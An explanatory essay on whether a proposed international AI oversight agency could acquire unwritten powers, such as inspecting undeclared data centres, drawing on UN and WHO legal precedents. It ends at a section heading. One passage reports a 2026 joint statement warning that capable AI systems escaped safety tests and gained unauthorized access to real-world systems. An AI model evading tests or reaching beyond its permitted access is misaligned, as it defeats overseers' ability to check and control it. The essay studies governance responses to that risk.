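# Would an International AI Oversight Body Acquire Powers Beyond Its Founding Treaty?

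## What a founding treaty settles, and the AI body now under discussion

States create international organizations by treaty to do work that no state can do alone, such as tracking epidemics or checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use. This founding treaty sets out the organization's purposes, organs and powers. Many organizations have later faced a task that seemed urgent but that their founding treaty did not mention. Members let some of them go ahead, but a court or a group of member states stopped others. In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of 21 countries, and then the Secretary-General of the United Nations, called for international oversight of the most capable AI systems. Whoever drafts a treaty for that purpose will have to consider whether the resulting agency might also take on tasks the treaty does not mention.

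Suppose states create an agency to verify that nobody trains an AI model above a certain size without agreed safety tests. Each member must declare its large data centres, which house the computers used to train such models. Inspectors may visit "declared data centres". Four years later, satellite images and electricity records point to a large site that one member never declared. May the inspectors visit it?

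A lawyer for the agency would answer yes, because the members gave it the duty to verify, and it can verify very little if it can inspect only the places a state chooses to list. A lawyer for the state would reply that the drafters wrote "declared" when they could have written "any", and that the state's parliament approved the treaty with that wording. International lawyers would take both arguments seriously, and they have established terms for the disagreement.

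### Written and unwritten powers

An *express power* is one that the founding treaty states in words, which here means the power to visit declared data centres. Any other power that the organization uses is unwritten. An *implied power* is an unwritten power justified on the ground that it follows from the purposes or duties stated in the treaty. Lawyers have long disputed how closely it must follow. On the wide view, which the International Court of Justice (the UN's court in The Hague) took in 1949, an organization holds the unwritten powers that are essential to performing its duties. On a narrower view, an unwritten power must be necessary for exercising an express power. Under the wide view, the agency could argue that its duty to verify entitles it to inspect the hidden data centre. Under the narrow view, it would have difficulty justifying that inspection, since inspectors can examine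 a declared site without entering an undeclared one.

The state's lawyer would rely on the *principle of speciality*. States have general authority over their own affairs, but an organization has only the powers its members gave it for its purposes. An AI agency could not police the privacy of chatbot users merely because it had the staff and expertise. Implied powers can justify additional powers and speciality limits them, but both depend on the organization's purposes. A vague and generous purpose clause, which negotiators often treat as a formality, can therefore matter as much as the list of powers that follows.

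An act outside an organization's powers is *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") and in principle has no legal effect, but few international organizations answer to a court that could annul their acts. The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion when an authorized UN organ or agency asks for one, but these opinions are not ordinarily binding. A state that considers an inspection ultra vires therefore tends to act on its own view of the law by refusing entry, withholding its contribution to the budget, or leaving the organization.

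*Subsequent practice* is what members and organs do under a treaty after it is made, used as evidence of what the treaty means. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), interpreters take such practice into account where it establishes the parties' agreement on the text's meaning. If three members in turn had opened undeclared data centres to the inspectors and nobody had protested, the agency would have a much better case against the fourth. The same visits would prove little if several members had protested each time. The question is harder when a majority of members votes for a new practice and a minority votes against it every time. The majority will point to years of consistent conduct by the organization, and the minority will answer that the parties have never agreed.

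### Five routes to a new power

There are five ways an organization can gain a power that its founding treaty does not state, and they differ in how much new consent they need from the members.

Interpretation by an organ or a court needs no new consent from members. The agency's director-general, its board, or a court with authority over it reads the existing text and concludes that it already grants the power. For example, "declared data centres" could be read to cover any site that a member had a duty to declare. The interpreter holds that members consented to a visit to such a site when they ratified the treaty. An organ can do this in a single meeting, which makes interpretation the obvious choice in a crisis. It also gives the losing state its best grievance, because nobody asked that state to agree.

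An oversight body can gain powers through practice that its members tolerate, without a vote or a signature. Inspectors may ask to see an undeclared site, and the state may agree for its own reasons while other members raise no objection. If this happens often enough, members come to expect it, and the practice eventually becomes an argument about what the treaty means. But the process is slow, and a state that sees where it is heading can easily prevent it by stating each time that it admits the inspectors voluntarily and sets no precedent.

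Members could expand the body's powers by vote. For example, the plenary, where every member has a seat, could adopt a resolution authorizing visits to undeclared sites. Governments that vote for the resolution openly commit themselves to it, but under majority rule the outvoted governments have not agreed to the new power. They can object that the plenary may use the powers in the treaty but may not add to them. That objection is much weaker if the treaty they ratified expressly allowed such votes.

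A new protocol is a further treaty attached to the first, and it binds only the states that sign and ratify it. Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), recommends starting an AI organization with a framework convention and adding protocols later, so that obligations grow as consensus permits. Huang would even give subsidiary bodies, such as one for evaluating frontier models, their own protocols with their own voting rules. This method is weak in the case of the hidden data centre, because the state that built it is the least likely to join a protocol on undeclared sites.

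A formal amendment changes the founding treaty itself and usually takes effect only after a large share of the members ratify it at home. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, an amendment needs two thirds of the votes in the plenary, and two thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. In 1999 the plenary approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but more than twenty years later too few members had accepted it for it to enter into force.

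Ranked by the consent an organization must collect before it has a power at all, interpretation is lowest, since it requires nothing further from the members, and amendment is highest, since it requires approval by most of their parliaments. The top of the ranking looks different to a single reluctant state. A protocol cannot bind that state against its will, whereas an amendment to a treaty like the IAEA's binds every member once enough of the others have accepted it, and a dissenter's remedy is to withdraw. The order is also less clear in the middle, because accepted practice requires less of each government than a vote does but needs nearly all of them to acquiesce, while a vote needs only a majority.

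### What an AI agency would inspect, and who would run it

Most proposals for inspecting AI start with *compute*, which means both the hardware used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation that hardware performs. The amount is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialized chips or more for weeks or months, using more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Chips are easier to track than finished models, which anyone with access can copy onto a disk, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, the buildings that house them are large, and their demand for electricity is hard to hide. Under a *compute threshold*, a developer must report, test or admit inspectors above a given amount of training calculation or a given size of chip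 cluster. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that it presumes carry systemic risk. Such thresholds become outdated because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less calculation. An agency with a fixed threshold in its founding treaty would soon have reason to lower it, or to inspect sites too small for anyone to have declared, and would need one of the five routes to do so.

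Nearly every proposal for the agency's structure borrows from the IAEA. The IAEA's plenary, the General Conference, meets once a year and gives each of some 180 members one vote. Between meetings, a board of 35 states runs the agency. The rules for choosing the board reserve seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and spread the rest across regions. A director-general heads the secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors. Inspectors report violations to the director-general, who passes them to the board, and the board can call on the state to comply and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot force its way into a site. Its power to inspect a given country also comes largely from a separate safeguards agreement with that country, since membership alone does not oblige a state to open its plants. In an AI agency on this pattern, the secretariat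 would usually be the first to meet a gap in the treaty, because its inspectors would be the ones seeking access to a hidden data centre, but the board would decide how to read the text. Most decisions on the IAEA's board take a simple majority, so if all 35 members vote, eighteen governments can in practice settle a question of interpretation for the whole membership.

### From the "IAEA for AI" to the proposals of 2026

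The comparison with the nuclear agency entered public debate in 2023. That May, three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They described an authority that could inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it.

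*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models, ranging from panels that would establish a scientific consensus to bodies that would enforce restrictions or respond to emergencies. Many of these bodies would never inspect anyone, so calling a body "an international AI agency" says little about its powers. The review also lists questions that designers had left open, including whether such a body should decide by consensus or by majority and what rules should govern updates to its mandate. These questions are linked, because each member could veto an extension of the mandate if it required consensus but not if it required only a majority. The review also cautions that a new agency may not appear at all, since in recent decades states have often preferred to extend existing rules and institutions. If they do so again,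 an organization founded for another purpose may be the one that acquires unwritten powers over AI.

The UN has so far created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments talk. Neither has any powers of compulsion to extend. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. GDN Online reported that its purpose was to discuss rules, not to make a treaty.

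Ten days later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed a treaty of another kind in Shanghai, the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li Qiang, China's premier, had proposed the organization there in July 2025, together with what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a thirteen-point road map for AI development and governance. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China had by then become the first to ratify, and the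 ministry's spokesman said that the organization would focus on practical cooperation and on building developing countries' capabilities, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

WAICO's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make sure that different systems can work together and support open-source development, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It is not an inspectorate. (The RCC is an association of communications authorities, mostly from post-Soviet states, and six of its members' governments signed the agreement.) WAICO's purposes are much wider. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organization is to promote global governance of AI and to ensure its "healthy, orderly development"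 in a safe and fair direction for all humanity. A lawyer who wanted WAICO to test models for dangerous abilities could argue that the word "ensure" in its purposes creates an implied power to do so. An opponent could invoke the principle of speciality and point to the modest list of functions.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may admit observers and has an express power to set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. It could therefore create a working group on model safety without seeking approval from national parliaments. The group could ask developers to submit models voluntarily, and after some years this might become an established practice among the members. But the Council's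 decision alone would not allow the group to oblige a company to open its data centre. How far the Council could go against the wishes of some members depends on its voting rule and on the clause for amending the agreement, neither of which the foreign ministry mentioned in its summary of the text.

The proposal closest to an IAEA-type agency is a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, which the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026. The signatories included the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they warned that capable AI systems had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. They wanted companies to carry out mandatory tests before launching models and to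 let qualified outside experts assess them, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The statement uses the weak verb "consider" and binds nobody, but the three tasks would leave very different amounts of room for growth. A body that sets standards can make them stricter over time, and whether that amounts to a new power depends on whether the standards bind. The hidden data centre falls under verification, and an agency with a duty to verify has a strong case for claiming whatever access it needs to do so. Under the convening task, states would decide what to do once they had met, but somebody must first determine that a model has crossed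 the threshold. If the secretariat does so, its technical finding will in effect summon governments to an emergency meeting. A treaty could leave that finding to the members, but this would lead to delay and bargaining over the facts.

Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. Most of the world's leading AI developers work in the United States and China, so an agency founded by the signatories alone could inspect few of the largest training sites, whatever powers its treaty gave it.

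Four days later Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister of Singapore, one of the signatories, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention, like the one on climate change, sets out principles and institutions and leaves most of the detailed obligations for later. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. He asked instead for clear limits on autonomous systems and for mechanisms to intervene when they misbehave. He also raised the possibility of a new institution and named two models, the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications. The ITU's technical recommendations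 are not binding unless governments write them into national regulation, as Huang observes, so an AI institution modelled on it could become influential without any new legal power. One modelled on the IAEA would face the question of undeclared sites fairly soon.

A framework convention also changes what it would mean for an agency to outgrow its founding treaty. If the members agree at the start that protocols will follow, a later protocol on inspections carries out the original plan, and nobody can fairly call it a seizure of power. But the first text will then contain broad aims and few express powers, and the agency will have to work from those aims until the protocols are adopted. Researchers have instead drafted treaties that set out inspection powers in detail.

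On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that accountability must reach the companies that build them. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he pointed to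 the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as the means for building that cooperation.

A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspection clauses, because the states with the most to hide, or the most to lose commercially, would fight over every word. A framework finished by late 2027 would more plausibly set out general duties and create a modest institution, providing for "independent oversight" without an agreed list of what the overseers may enter, copy or stop. The institution's staff and members would then have to work out in practice what that phrase meant.

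## The United Nations: peacekeeping without a clause in the Charter

The UN has used unwritten powers since its first years. Under its founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, the Security Council has primary responsibility for peace and can issue binding orders, which any of its five permanent members can veto. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, discusses, recommends and approves the budget. The drafters expected members to promise troops to the Council in special agreements under Article 43, but no state has concluded one. The Charter has no clause on peacekeeping, in which foreign soldiers help to hold a ceasefire with the host government's permission. The UN has sent such forces since 1956. The legal case for them rests partly on an idea the International Court of Justice accepted in 1949, in a case about compensation.

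### A murdered mediator and two tests for implied powers

In September 1948 members of Lehi, a Zionist armed group, shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. Other UN staff had been harmed on duty, and in December the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could demand compensation from a state responsible for such an injury. It asked separately about the UN's own loss, such as the cost of replacing an official, and the loss to the victim or the victim's family. Governments had long claimed compensation for harm to their own citizens, but no clause in the Charter lets the UN do the same for its staff.

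In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice reasoned that the UN must send people to dangerous places, and that they will do their jobs properly only if they can count on protection. An official who relied on a home government for protection might become less independent of it, and a stateless official would have no government to rely on. The Court therefore took a wide view of implied powers. It held that the UN has powers "by necessary implication, as being essential to the performance of its duties", including the power to bring claims when its officials are harmed. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own loss, and by 11 to 4 that it could also claim for the victim's. They allowed claims even against states outside the UN, as Israel then was, reasoning that fifty states, a very large majority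 of those then existing, could create an organization whose legal standing did not depend on recognition by the rest.

The American judge Green Hackworth disagreed about the loss to the victim and his family. The *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949) takes the narrow view that the UN could add only the powers it needed to exercise those its members had listed. He allowed the claim for the UN's own loss because the Charter expressly grants the organization legal capacity, and a body that can sign contracts and own property must be able to defend its interests. He saw no such link for the loss to the victim and his family. The victim was still a citizen of a country whose government could bring a claim, and if states wanted the UN to do it instead, they could sign an agreement allowing it. He also noted that the clause on staff independence, on which the majority had relied, appears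 in nearly the same words in the treaties of the International Monetary Fund, the World Health Organization and several other bodies, so the majority's reasoning would give all of them the same new power.

Suppose a UN mediator dies because a member state failed to provide the protection it owed. The UN pays the family $50,000 under its staff rules, but the family has lost $200,000 in future earnings. Both tests allow the UN to recover its $50,000. The majority's test also allows it to claim the other $150,000, because mediators need to know that the UN will support them. Under Hackworth's test, only the mediator's own government can claim the $150,000, since the UN can exercise every power the Charter lists without claiming it.

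Hackworth and the majority also disagreed about the facts. He thought the existing remedies were fully effective, while the majority doubted that a victim's government would always be able or willing to act. The majority's test became standard, although the Court applied the principle of speciality strictly in 1996, when it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons.

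### Suez and the Congo

In late October 1956 Israel attacked Egypt, and Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal, soon joined in. Britain and France vetoed the Security Council's attempts to respond, so the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 4 November the Assembly asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to plan a force that would "secure and supervise" a ceasefire, and it approved his plan within three days. No state voted against the force, but France and the Soviet Union were among the 19 that abstained on the first resolution.

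Hammarskjöld immediately set a limit on the new power. He told the Assembly in a report that it could raise a force from willing contributors but could not station it in any country without that government's consent. The UN Emergency Force therefore went into Egypt with Egypt's permission. The International Court of Justice later quoted the report in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962).

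The Security Council itself started the second operation. In July 1960 the newly independent Congo appealed for help after its army mutinied and Belgium, the former colonial power, sent in troops. On 14 July the Council authorized Hammarskjöld to provide military assistance, and four days later he reported that some 3,500 soldiers had arrived. The Soviet Union voted for the resolution and France abstained. Soviet support ended that autumn. The Congo's president had dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, whom Moscow backed, and Soviet leaders accused Hammarskjöld of siding with Lumumba's enemies.

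The Assembly divided the cost of both forces among all members, largely in the proportions it used for the regular budget. For the Congo it charged them $48.5 million for 1960 and $100 million for the first ten months of 1961, more than the UN's regular budget for that year.

The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force. According to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964–1968, Volume XXXIII*, it argued that operations like the one in the Congo conflicted with its national interests. The Court had to answer a separate, constitutional objection, that only the Security Council may decide on action to keep the peace and arrange the funding, through the Article 43 agreements. On this view, the Assembly can only recommend, and a state free to ignore a recommendation cannot owe money for carrying it out. France had paid towards the Middle East force but refused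 to pay for the one in the Congo, and it too denied that the Assembly could use its control of the budget to turn recommendations into obligations. Both countries held vetoes in the Security Council, which would be worth much less if a majority in the Assembly could charge them for operations they opposed.

An amendment to the Charter would have removed the doubt. But every permanent member of the Security Council must ratify an amendment, as the US Senate's *United Nations Charter Amendments* explains, so either objector could have blocked it. In December 1961 the Assembly turned to the Court instead.

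### What the Court decided in 1962

The Assembly asked only whether the money spent on the two forces counted as "expenses of the Organization", which members must bear under Article 17 of the Charter. France had wanted the Court to consider first whether the Assembly's decisions on the spending conformed to the Charter, but the other members rejected that wording. Judge Jean Spiropoulos took the rejection as a sign that the Assembly did not want the Court to examine the legality of decisions it had been applying for years, so he declined to do so. The rest of the majority considered themselves free to look at the whole Charter.

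The majority began with the text of Article 17, which contains the word "expenses" without qualification, although the drafters had written "administrative budgets" in the same article when they wanted a narrower meaning. They then noted that the Assembly had voted money every year since 1947 for unforeseen costs of keeping the peace, and that nobody had voted against it except in three years when the resolution also covered decorations for the Korean War. They also pointed out that the Security Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", which does not mean exclusive. The Assembly must refer a question to the Council when "action" is needed, but the majority read that word as covering only coercive action. On that reading, the Assembly could set up a force that entered a country with its government's consent, because such a force is not coercive.

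In 1962 the Court also said it would presume that an act is within the UN's powers when the act is plausibly appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. This was a looser test than the one it used in 1949, which asked whether a power was essential to the UN's duties, and the UN's purposes include international peace. The judges added that the purposes were not unlimited and that spending outside them would not count as an expense of the organization. But an objector now had to show that an operation served none of them. Even if the wrong organ had acted, they thought, the resulting expense could still be a valid expense of the UN.

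The drafters considered giving the International Court of Justice final authority to interpret the Charter, but decided against it. Each organ must therefore determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least", as the Court put it, and the presumption that the organ acted within its powers usually goes untested.

The opinion gives much less support to an organization that wants to act on a state's territory against that state's will. The majority accepted that the Assembly could create bodies for "investigation, observation and supervision", but held that their use depended on the consent of the states concerned. An AI agency that relied on this reasoning could probably justify setting up a new team of inspectors, but it would have a harder time justifying their entry into an undeclared data centre after the government had refused.

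The vote was nine to five. The International Court of Justice lists the dissenters as President Winiarski and Judges Basdevant, Moreno Quintana, Koretsky and Bustamante y Rivero. They included the French and Soviet judges, but also one from Argentina and one from Peru, so the division did not simply follow Cold War lines. Some judges who voted with the majority had doubts about its reasoning. Percy Spender, an Australian, denied that a majority's repeated practice could make an act lawful if it had originally been beyond the organ's powers, especially where a minority had objected. In the *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, the British judge complained that the Court had said which sums were expenses of the organization but had not spelled out what each member owed.

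### The attempt to collect

The Assembly voted to accept the opinion in December 1962, but the opinion was only advisory, and France and the Soviet Union still did not pay. The remaining sanction was Article 19 of the Charter, under which a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach the amount of its contributions for the previous two full years. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed that limit and France was close to it. The United States decided to insist on the rule.

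Other governments feared that the Soviet Union would walk out. So when the Assembly met on 1 December 1964, its members agreed to take up only matters that they could settle without objection, according to the UN General Assembly's *Statement by the Secretary-General*. Avoiding votes meant they didn't have to decide who was entitled to vote. The Assembly did almost no substantive work that winter, and Britain's delegate later spoke of a "vast voteless wilderness". On 18 February 1965 Albania forced a vote, and the session broke off without a ruling on Article 19.

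During the recess Canada and Britain withdrew their support for the American position. That summer Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, wrote in the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that the Court and an overwhelming majority had once backed the United States, but the Assembly would no longer do so. He advised against asking for a vote, because the likely outcome was a consensus that let the Soviets and the French "off the hook". Instead, he wrote, the United States should declare that if the members would not make the great powers pay for major operations they opposed, it would not feel bound to pay for such operations either. Rusk saw an advantage in this, since African and Asian states now made up a large part of the Assembly and might outvote Washington. He repeated in a conversation recorded in Judd's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the United States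 would want the same privilege as France and the Soviet Union.

On 1 September 1965 the members adopted a settlement without a vote. Under its text, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965), the Assembly would return to its normal procedure, nobody would raise Article 19 over the Middle East and Congo forces, and members would cover the deficit through voluntary contributions, with substantial sums from the highly developed countries. Albania's delegate immediately announced that his country would contribute nothing. NZPA-Reuter's *Non-Paying U.N. Members Absolved* reported that France, the Soviet Union and about a dozen other countries had been threatened with losing their votes. Article 19 stayed in the Charter, and the Assembly has since applied it to smaller states that fell behind on their payments.

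The members had therefore established that peacekeeping was lawful, but they could not make its strongest opponents pay for it. Since the crisis, the Security Council has authorized the peacekeeping forces, so a permanent member can veto an operation before it incurs any costs. Voluntary contributions and the countries that supplied the troops paid for much of the force that the Council sent to Cyprus in 1964. For a new force in Egypt in 1973, the Assembly opened a separate account with a special scale, under which the permanent members pay more than their ordinary share and poorer countries pay less. Later operations have generally followed that model. The payments are again compulsory, but a permanent member now has to pay only for operations it has allowed, so France and the Soviet Union got most of the control they had wanted despite losing the argument about the Charter.

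The need for consent also limited peacekeeping in practice. In May 1967 Egypt asked the UN Emergency Force to leave. Secretary-General U Thant concluded that he had no right to keep it there, and war between Israel and its neighbours broke out within three weeks.

### Rules for every state

In 2001 the Security Council began to use a different unwritten power, that of imposing general rules on all states. It had always been able to bind all members, but until then it had done so to deal with particular crises, for example by banning trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait. On 28 September, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373. This required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The resolution was not confined to any country or conflict and had no end date.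 Many of its duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified and that was not yet in force, so the Council bound all UN members at once to rules that nearly all of them had still been free to reject.

The Charter does not mention general lawmaking by the Council. Defenders of the practice rely on Chapter VII, which lets the Council identify a "threat to the peace" and choose measures in response. They argue that terrorism in general can be such a threat, and that the Charter's list of measures is open-ended. Critics reply that the drafters designed these powers for temporary emergencies, and that states make general law by consenting to treaties. If the Council's fifteen members can legislate for every state, the five with vetoes, unlike other states, can each block any law they do not want to be bound by.

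Few governments raised this objection in the weeks after the attacks. More did so in April 2004, when the Council debated resolution 1540, which obliges all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected to the Council legislating for the world, and India warned that the Council was taking on new and wider powers. Both had nuclear weapons and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had particular reason to worry about obligations they had not signed. The sponsors negotiated for months and made concessions. The resolution states that it does not alter members' rights and duties under existing weapons treaties, and the committee set up to monitor its implementation had a mandate of only two years. Pakistan then voted in favour, and the resolution passed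 unanimously.

Both resolutions are still in force, and the Council has extended the mandate of the 1540 committee until 2032. One reason is that the permanent members all wanted the rules. They do not always agree, and the Council took no action when the nuclear inspectorate reported Syria to it in 2011. Another reason is that the rules give governments wide discretion. Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism, so each state applies its own definition, and some have used the resolution against peaceful opponents. Resolution 1540 calls for "appropriate effective" laws and lets each state decide what those are. The committees collect reports and arrange technical help, but they do not inspect or punish. A government that disliked the Council's method could comply with little effort, while open defiance would have made it look sympathetic to terrorists. This is good evidence that states will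 tolerate a large new power when they share its aim and can decide how to carry it out, but weaker evidence that they would accept intrusive duties imposed in the same way.

### The Kadi judgment

The Council met more resistance over its sanctions lists, which directly affected named people. In October 2001 a Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The listing, under a sanctions system the Council had created in 1999 with resolution 1267, required all states to freeze his assets. Kadi had no hearing, the committee did not show him the evidence, and no UN court could review its decision.

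The European Union froze Kadi's assets through its own regulation, which he challenged in the EU's courts. The lower court dismissed his case in 2005. It reasoned that UN members' duties under the Charter prevail over their other treaty obligations, and that it could test the Security Council's decision only against the most basic norms of international law. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed this ruling. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because the EU had breached his rights to be heard, to effective court review and to property. The judges stressed that they were reviewing an EU law and not the Security Council's resolution. They left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

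Kadi's name therefore remained on the UN list, and EU governments still had a duty to the Council to freeze his money. But the Council could not freeze money in European banks itself, so if European judges would not enforce its listings, the system would fail in one of the places where it mattered most. In December 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. In 2011 it strengthened the Ombudsperson's role, so that a recommended removal now takes effect after 60 days unless the committee decides by consensus to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, and in July 2013 he won his second case in the EU's highest court, against an attempt to list him again with a short statement of reasons. People on the Council's other sanctions lists cannot take their cases to the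 Ombudsperson.

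## The World Health Organization: one power denied, one taken, then limits written in

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency for health, has a much narrower field than the Security Council and cannot order states to do anything in an emergency. But its founding treaty, the Constitution, gives it the very broad purpose of pursuing "the highest possible level of health" for all peoples. The last of its 22 listed functions is to take "all necessary action" towards that aim. In 1993 a majority of members tried to bring the organization into the legal argument over nuclear weapons, and the International Court of Justice stopped them. In 2003 the secretariat began warning travellers away from infected cities, although no rule expressly allowed this, and the members let it keep the power.

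### The question about nuclear weapons

Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico proposed that the WHO's plenary, the World Health Assembly, ask the Court for an advisory opinion. The question was whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO Constitution. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (Weeramantry, 1996) recounts the debate, in which Vanuatu's delegate described cancers, miscarriages and deformed babies in the Pacific after decades of nuclear activity there. The United States, Britain, France and Russia objected. The WHO's legal counsel advised that the health effects of nuclear weapons fell squarely within the organization's mandate but that the general lawfulness of using them did not. The Assembly approved the request by secret ballot, with 73 votes to 40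 and 10 abstentions.

In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice refused, by 11 votes to 3, to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. Under the UN Charter, a specialized agency such as the WHO may ask the court only legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The judges accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people if they are used. But they found that none of the WHO's 22 functions covered whether a hazardous act was lawful, and they saw no need to imply such a power, because the injuries and the hospital beds and clean water the WHO had to plan for would be the same whether or not the act was lawful.

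The Assembly also cited a 1987 conclusion by WHO experts that the only way to treat the health effects of nuclear war was to prevent it, and argued that prevention required clarity about the law. The Court replied that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its listed functions. It added that the experts had declined to outline the political steps toward prevention.

The Court then applied its test for implied powers from the 1949 case on injured UN staff. The judges held that the WHO's purposes did not necessarily imply a power to rule on the legality of nuclear weapons, and that finding such a power would disregard the principle of speciality. They also considered that the UN system leaves disarmament and the use of force to the UN itself. If any agency could take up the legality of a weapon merely because the weapon affected its objectives, the idea of a specialized agency would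 mean almost nothing.

The opinion offers little support to an organization that wants to expand its powers by majority vote. Supporters of the request argued that the Court must presume a resolution valid once the required majority had passed it. The Court answered that correct procedure cannot cure a decision that exceeds the organization's powers. It also declined to treat the vote as subsequent practice, because members had adopted the resolution over opposition as soon as the question of legality came up, and the WHO's earlier resolutions on nuclear war had not addressed legality.

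Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka wrote the main dissent. He reasoned that if a nuclear attack destroyed a country's health service, the WHO would be the only health authority the country could turn to, so it had to plan ahead. He thought the WHO had as much right to ask whether nuclear weapons were legal as whether a cancer-causing drug was, because its strategy would depend on the answer. He rejected the idea of UN agencies working in isolation from one another, and noted that the Court had never before refused a request from an authorized UN body.

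Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana thought the majority had misread the question. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of his dissent, he took the WHO to be asking only whether using nuclear weapons would breach a member's obligations under the WHO Constitution. This objection is harder to answer, because the legal counsel had told the Assembly that this narrower question was within its competence. The majority replied that an agency may not ask for an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions, but that assumes the point in dispute.

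The sponsors of the request got an opinion anyway. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the Court agreed by 13 votes to 1 to reply. The Charter lets the General Assembly ask about "any legal question", but some states argued that, like the WHO, it could ask only about its own activities. According to the United Nations' summary of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges saw no need to settle this because the Charter gives the General Assembly a role in disarmament and in developing international law. They found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war. But they split seven to seven on a passage that left open whether a state could use them if its survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote decided the matter.

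So the refusal did the sponsors little harm. The judges might have hesitated longer before refusing if the WHO had been the only body able to ask. They would probably also refuse an AI agency that asked whether an army's use of an AI weapon was lawful, because other parts of the UN deal with armaments. The 1996 opinion is a much weaker argument against the agency's claim to inspect an undeclared data centre, because looking for hidden computing power would be the agency's own work.

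### SARS and the travel warnings

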